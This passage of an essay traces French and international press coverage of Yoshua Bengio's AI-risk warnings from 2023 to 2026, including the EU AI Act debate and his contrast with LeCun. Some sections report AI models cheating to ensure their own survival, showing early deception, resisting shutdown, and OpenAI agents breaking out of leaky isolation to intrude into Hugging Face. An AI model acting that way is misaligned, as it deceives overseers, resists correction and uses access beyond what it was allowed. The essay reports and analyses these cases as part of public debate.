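PaperGeek is not a national newspaper, and its short article, adapted from an American site, does not show what *Le Monde* or *Le Figaro* published. Open web searches found no article about Bengio from *Le Figaro*, *Libération*, *Les Echos* or *Le Monde* between May and September 2023. Paywalls and incomplete search indexes could explain this, so the searches do not establish that the four newspapers ignored him or avoided describing him as remorseful.

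A second-hand account of the weeks just before appeared in November 2023 in the bulletin of the French computing society, the Société informatique de France (2023). The bulletin dated the double interview in *Le Monde* to 28 April, the same day as the LeCun interview with the headline about obscurantism. According to the bulletin, Bengio feared a loss of control. Emmanuel Didier's summary of the double interview mentions only Bengio's concerns about errors, the news media and democracy. If the bulletin is right, *Le Monde* reported Bengio's fear of a loss of control a month before the BBC asked about his feelings.

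The bulletin also cites a 4 May item about Hinton on the *Les Echos* website, and says that he had "basculé dans le pessimisme radical" (swung into radical pessimism). The phrase suggests a conversion, but it is the bulletin's own and describes Hinton. Neither the bulletin's passage on the three prizewinners nor Laurent's article calls any of them *repenti* (repentant). The portrayal of Bengio as repentant did reach French readers, but there is no evidence so far that it was common in the national press.

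### For and against the repentance framing

Bengio gave journalists good reasons to write about remorse. His own essay is largely about his feelings, and in late August he told Time that it was very hard psychologically to realise that work he had meant for the good of humanity "may actually be catastrophic". He compared this to believing you have acted well all your life and then learning that you have been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

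Bengio's change of mind also carries more weight than the doubts of someone who had always disliked the technology, because he had spent decades on this research and had every reason to think well of it.

But Bengio did not say that he wished he had never done the work, which is what "regret" suggests. He regretted ignoring its possible misuse, and he still thought AI could bring large benefits if people managed the risks. Hinton's remarks fit the label better. In a New York Times interview that Pringle quotes, Hinton answered guilt about the past by consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it anyway. Bengio was asking whether to continue in the same direction, and he told Time that he intended to move towards technical research on safety.

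The French word *repenti* would be even more misleading. It commonly refers to a former mafia member who testifies against his old associates, and Bengio had not left AI research or accused his colleagues of a crime.

A story about Bengio's feelings also lets readers decide whether he seems sincere without considering whether AI systems might escape human control, and it gives those who find him too emotional an easy reason to dismiss the warning. The framing can even distort the chronology. Time originally dated his first public warnings to May, the month of the extinction statement and the BBC interview, and later corrected this to March. When he signed the pause letter in March, he explained his decision with arguments about manipulation, competition and the concentration of power.

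### How often the news mentioned existential risk

Bengio's warnings competed for space with many other stories about the harms of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how often news media in 27 countries reported different kinds of AI risk between January 2022 and October 2024. The study collected 42,853 articles and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out those that reported a harm or risk and to sort the risks into categories. Existential risk, which in this study includes loss of control and AI that acts against human interests, appears in 9.0% of the European articles, 6.7% of the North American ones and 7.24% worldwide.

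These are percentages of the 16,312 articles that reported something negative about AI, not of all AI coverage. The worldwide figure amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the articles the researchers collected. Europe and the Middle East tied for the most attention to existential risk, but European journalists still wrote far more about more immediate harms. Of the European articles that reported negative effects, 52.2% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 34.3% mentioned legal problems such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

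The difference between Europe and North America is small, and when the researchers checked 1,060 of the model's summaries by hand, they found that it had put 14.6% in a clearly wrong category. The regional figures also cover almost three years, so they cannot show whether coverage rose after the extinction statement.

The comparison is even weaker for France, because the researchers collected only free-to-read articles in English. That excludes the French-language articles in *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro*, *Libération* and *Les Echos*. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a later study by the same three researchers, is narrower and also uses only English-language articles. It compares six countries, of which the United Kingdom is the only one in Europe.

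## The European AI law in autumn 2023 and French coverage since

In November 2023 Bengio wrote in *Le Monde* on a narrower subject, what European law should require of the companies that build the largest AI models. On 27 November the newspaper's website published *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), a tribune, or signed opinion piece by outside contributors. In it, Bengio, Raja Chatila, Nicolas Miailhe and eleven other AI specialists argued that Europe would weaken its historic position if it gave up on ambitious rules for AI. Chatila and Miailhe had both signed the pause letter in March.

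### What the European Union was negotiating

The dispute concerned foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used to build many applications. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, did not mention them. It set legal duties according to the risk of each use, so a program that ranks job applicants would face stricter rules than one that recommends films. That approach is hard to apply to a model with thousands of possible uses. In November 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, added "general-purpose" systems to the draft. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of foundation models.

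Under the Parliament's version, these companies would have to meet transparency and accountability standards, prevent and manage risks, and give their customers complete and clear documentation. Independent experts would test the models before release and regularly afterwards. France, Germany and Italy resisted these articles in the final negotiations, and the signatories feared that a voluntary code of conduct would replace them.

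### The argument of the tribune

The signatories start from the two phases of making generative AI. First a developer trains a model on enormous amounts of data. Then the same company or another turns it into a product, either general, such as ChatGPT, or specialised for a particular industry. The signatories call the models notoriously unreliable and say that even their designers do not understand precisely how they work. A manufacturer of medical software can test its own product, but it usually cannot retrain someone else's model or inspect its training data.

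The signatories conclude that putting nearly all the legal burden on companies in the second phase would be neither fair nor desirable. They also think it would harm French industry, whose successes in aircraft, cars, health and energy rest on decades of experience in making critical functions safe. These companies could end up solely liable for faults in models they did not build. The argument was shrewd in France because it appealed to the national interest, as the government did, but on behalf of the many French companies that would buy models rather than the few that build them.

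Poor understanding of the models also creates a difficulty for the signatories, because a developer cannot fully document what it does not understand. It can still run tests, record failures and describe how it trained the model. The proposed duties would therefore have had some substance, but they would not have made a model as predictable as an aircraft part.

The signatories say briefly that the application of the voluntary code would be very uncertain. The laboratories had ignored the pause letter that year, which supported this view. The signatories add that Europe would be retreating just as China, the United Kingdom and the United States were taking action, and cite President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October.

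Finally, they claim that compliance would help Europe's new model makers by giving them a "label de confiance" (a mark of trust) at home and abroad. This is the weakest step in their argument, because companies would have good reason to seek such a label without a law if customers valued it highly, and the signatories don't estimate what compliance would cost. Still, buyers would probably trust a label backed by outside testing more than a promise that companies wrote themselves.

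In the op-ed, the signatories warn of disinformation, fraud, cybersecurity accidents and damage to democracy. They do not mention extinction or remorse. They come closest to the loss of human control when they say models may carry out unwanted actions. *Le Monde*'s introduction presents Bengio as one of fourteen specialists and does not call him a father or godfather of AI.

Bengio still worried about extinction, which he had discussed in his reply to LeCun only weeks earlier, but a reader who knew him only from this tribune would have thought he was an expert on product safety. Fourteen people had to agree on the text, and familiar harms were more likely to persuade the negotiators because the AI Act was meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

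### The French case against binding rules

In a joint paper in November 2023, the three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate uses, as the Commission had first proposed. They opposed imposing untested rules on models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct. There would be no penalties at first, but sanctions could be added later. Critics called this approach voluntary, which is not very different from a duty without penalties.

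Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had the most at stake of any French company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that strict rules for products would improve the models anyway, because companies bound by those rules would choose suppliers whose models made compliance easy. This is a good answer to the tribune, since it would protect buyers without a separate law for model makers. But it works only if buyers have a real choice of supplier, and a small manufacturer has little power over OpenAI or Google. The French government also feared that heavy obligations would protect the American leaders, which could afford lawyers and testing. In December President Macron warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

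The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. All these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

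The signatories thus got binding duties, and the governments could take some comfort that the heaviest ones apply only to the most powerful models. Investors still backed Mistral. According to the French daily l'Opinion, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML put €1.3 billion into the company at a valuation of €11.7 billion, almost double its June 2024 valuation. One investment cannot show what the law costs smaller companies. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, told the newspaper that the fear of falling behind increasingly motivates Europeans.

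### Bengio's alarm and his optimism

In October 2025 the news weekly *L'Express* interviewed Bengio under a headline in which he "almost" hopes that the AI bubble will burst. In its introduction, the weekly called him "le parrain de l'IA moderne" (the godfather of modern AI) and reported that he was worried about reasoning models that may even cheat to ensure their own survival, and that he urged Europe to wake up. When Bengio (2025) shared the interview on Bluesky on 30 October, he instead stressed the optimism he had expressed about technical solutions to the risks, and Europe's urgent need to remain competitive and independent in AI.

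Bengio had asked Europe for rules in the 2023 op-ed, and he now also wanted it to build its own AI. In another post that November, he wrote that countries caught between the great powers would probably soon be unable to develop the most advanced AI alone, and that they needed to work together and choose their approach carefully.

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. He had since founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Companies train today's leading models to be helpful or engaging, and Bengio thinks a system trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden aims, mislead people or resist being switched off. A Scientist AI would instead learn to make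 truthful predictions about the world, with probabilities attached. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to please anyone. Bengio thinks it could speed up scientific discovery and act as an independent check on AI systems that pursue goals.

Bengio is now "very confident" that such a system is possible, though he admits that few people who work on catastrophic risks share his view. Even if he is right, companies would have to use it, and a year earlier he had said they could make "the fast buck" from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He also accepts that people could misuse a safe system for political ends. He remains much less sure about what companies and governments will do than about what engineers can build.

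Ten days after Goldman's article, French viewers could see a darker portrait of Bengio. Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) summarises a 71-minute interview with HugoDécrypte, a French journalist with a large YouTube following, and presents it as a conversation about a coming catastrophe. According to the summary, Bengio explains why people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI and warns that little time is left to establish effective governance. Either Goldman's headline or this summary, read alone, would give a poor idea of what he thought that month.

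At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Some advanced models had begun to show early signs of deception and cheating. Bengio could now point to examples of behaviour that critics could dismiss as science fiction in 2023.

### "On perd le contrôle"

AFP interviewed Bengio in Montreal on 15 September 2026. The financial website Boursorama published the French dispatch the next day as *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026) ("we're losing control"). AFP introduces him as a pioneer and "l'un des pères" (one of the fathers) of AI. The copy in the Haitian newspaper Le Nouvelliste, *IA : "on perd le contrôle"* (2026), also mentions that he shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. The English version, RTL Today's *'We're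 losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), leaves out LeCun and calls only Hinton a "godfather".

Bengio's warnings had become topical after two recent events. Employees had resigned from major AI companies, warning of threats to human life, and OpenAI had disclosed that in July a group of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bengio considered this kind of autonomous action the central threat, because such agents could get past any company's security. He also feared that the agents would form personal relationships with people and persuade them to act against the common interest, which could harm democracy.

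Bengio asked for international control of AI comparable to that of nuclear weapons, with institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. He said all companies would have to comply, especially the American ones that dominate the industry, and that society needed time to put these measures in place. He had made similar requests when he signed the pause letter. He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and said that the shutdown of a banking system would already be very serious.

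The headline departs slightly from Bengio's words. He said that companies had good reason to warn that AI was moving too fast and "that we're losing control". In the English version, the companies speak of losing control and he endorses their warning. The French sentence is more ambiguous, since "on perd le contrôle" could also be his own conclusion. Either way, the headline represents his opinion much better than the BBC's "lost over life's work" did in 2023.

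AFP still calls Bengio a founder of AI, as the press did in 2023, but there is no mention of remorse in its English text or in the opening of the French one. David Laurent put Bengio's "regrets" in a headline in June 2023, whereas AFP's headline is a claim about AI systems that readers can check against events such as the Hugging Face break-in. AFP also reports that the governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars (about 216 million US dollars) the day after the interview, which readers need to know in order to judge him. Like LeCun at Meta in 2023, Bengio now leads work that benefits if people accept his account of the problem, although LawZero is a non-profit organisation.

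### LeCun's new opponents

In June 2026 LeCun spoke at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, where the audience welcomed him as a local hero. He had left Meta after the company pushed his research laboratory towards short-term goals and discussed limiting what its researchers could publish, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He now runs a start-up, AMI Labs. Meta's commercial interest therefore no longer explains his support for open models, but he still has a stake in the debate because AMI Labs is betting that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

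At VivaTech he accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI practically illegal, and said anyone who blocks the technology as dangerous is a "medieval obscurantist". He had made a similar charge in *Le Monde* in April 2023. TechCentral.ie reported that this time he was reacting to an American decision to block foreigners from using two Anthropic models. French Tech Journal's account of the session does not mention Bengio.

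In October, LeCun called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He was also unconcerned about the Hugging Face break-in, saying that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the isolated environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause, but in 2023 he had argued that engineers could test powerful systems safely in isolation, and here a leading company had failed to isolate them. Bengio draws a lesson from the incident about what AI agents can do, while LeCun draws one about careless engineering.

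Journalists still tended to divide the debate into two sides in autumn 2026, though often with Amodei in Bengio's former place. On the French site Developpez.com, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* presents LeCun and Amodei as representing two radically different visions. The introduction to Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) sets Amodei against Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide to the debate published by eNCA, describes "warring camps" but also includes "a cautious middle".

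Coverage still paired Bengio with LeCun. Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three "godfathers" who is not deeply worried. In February Fadi Daou, the director of the ethics organisation Globethics, had compared Bengio and LeCun at length in *Safety vs Innovation?* (2026). He sets Bengio's fear of catastrophe against LeCun's emphasis on innovation, then says that both are right and that choosing between them would be misleading.

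Daou is right that safety and innovation are compatible. LeCun and Bengio both want to replace today's dominant designs with safer ones, but LeCun would give machines objectives and build safety into them, while Bengio wants a core system without goals. They also disagree about open models, and Daou himself lists the release of powerful ones among Bengio's worries. A government deciding whether companies may publish such a model cannot follow both men's advice.
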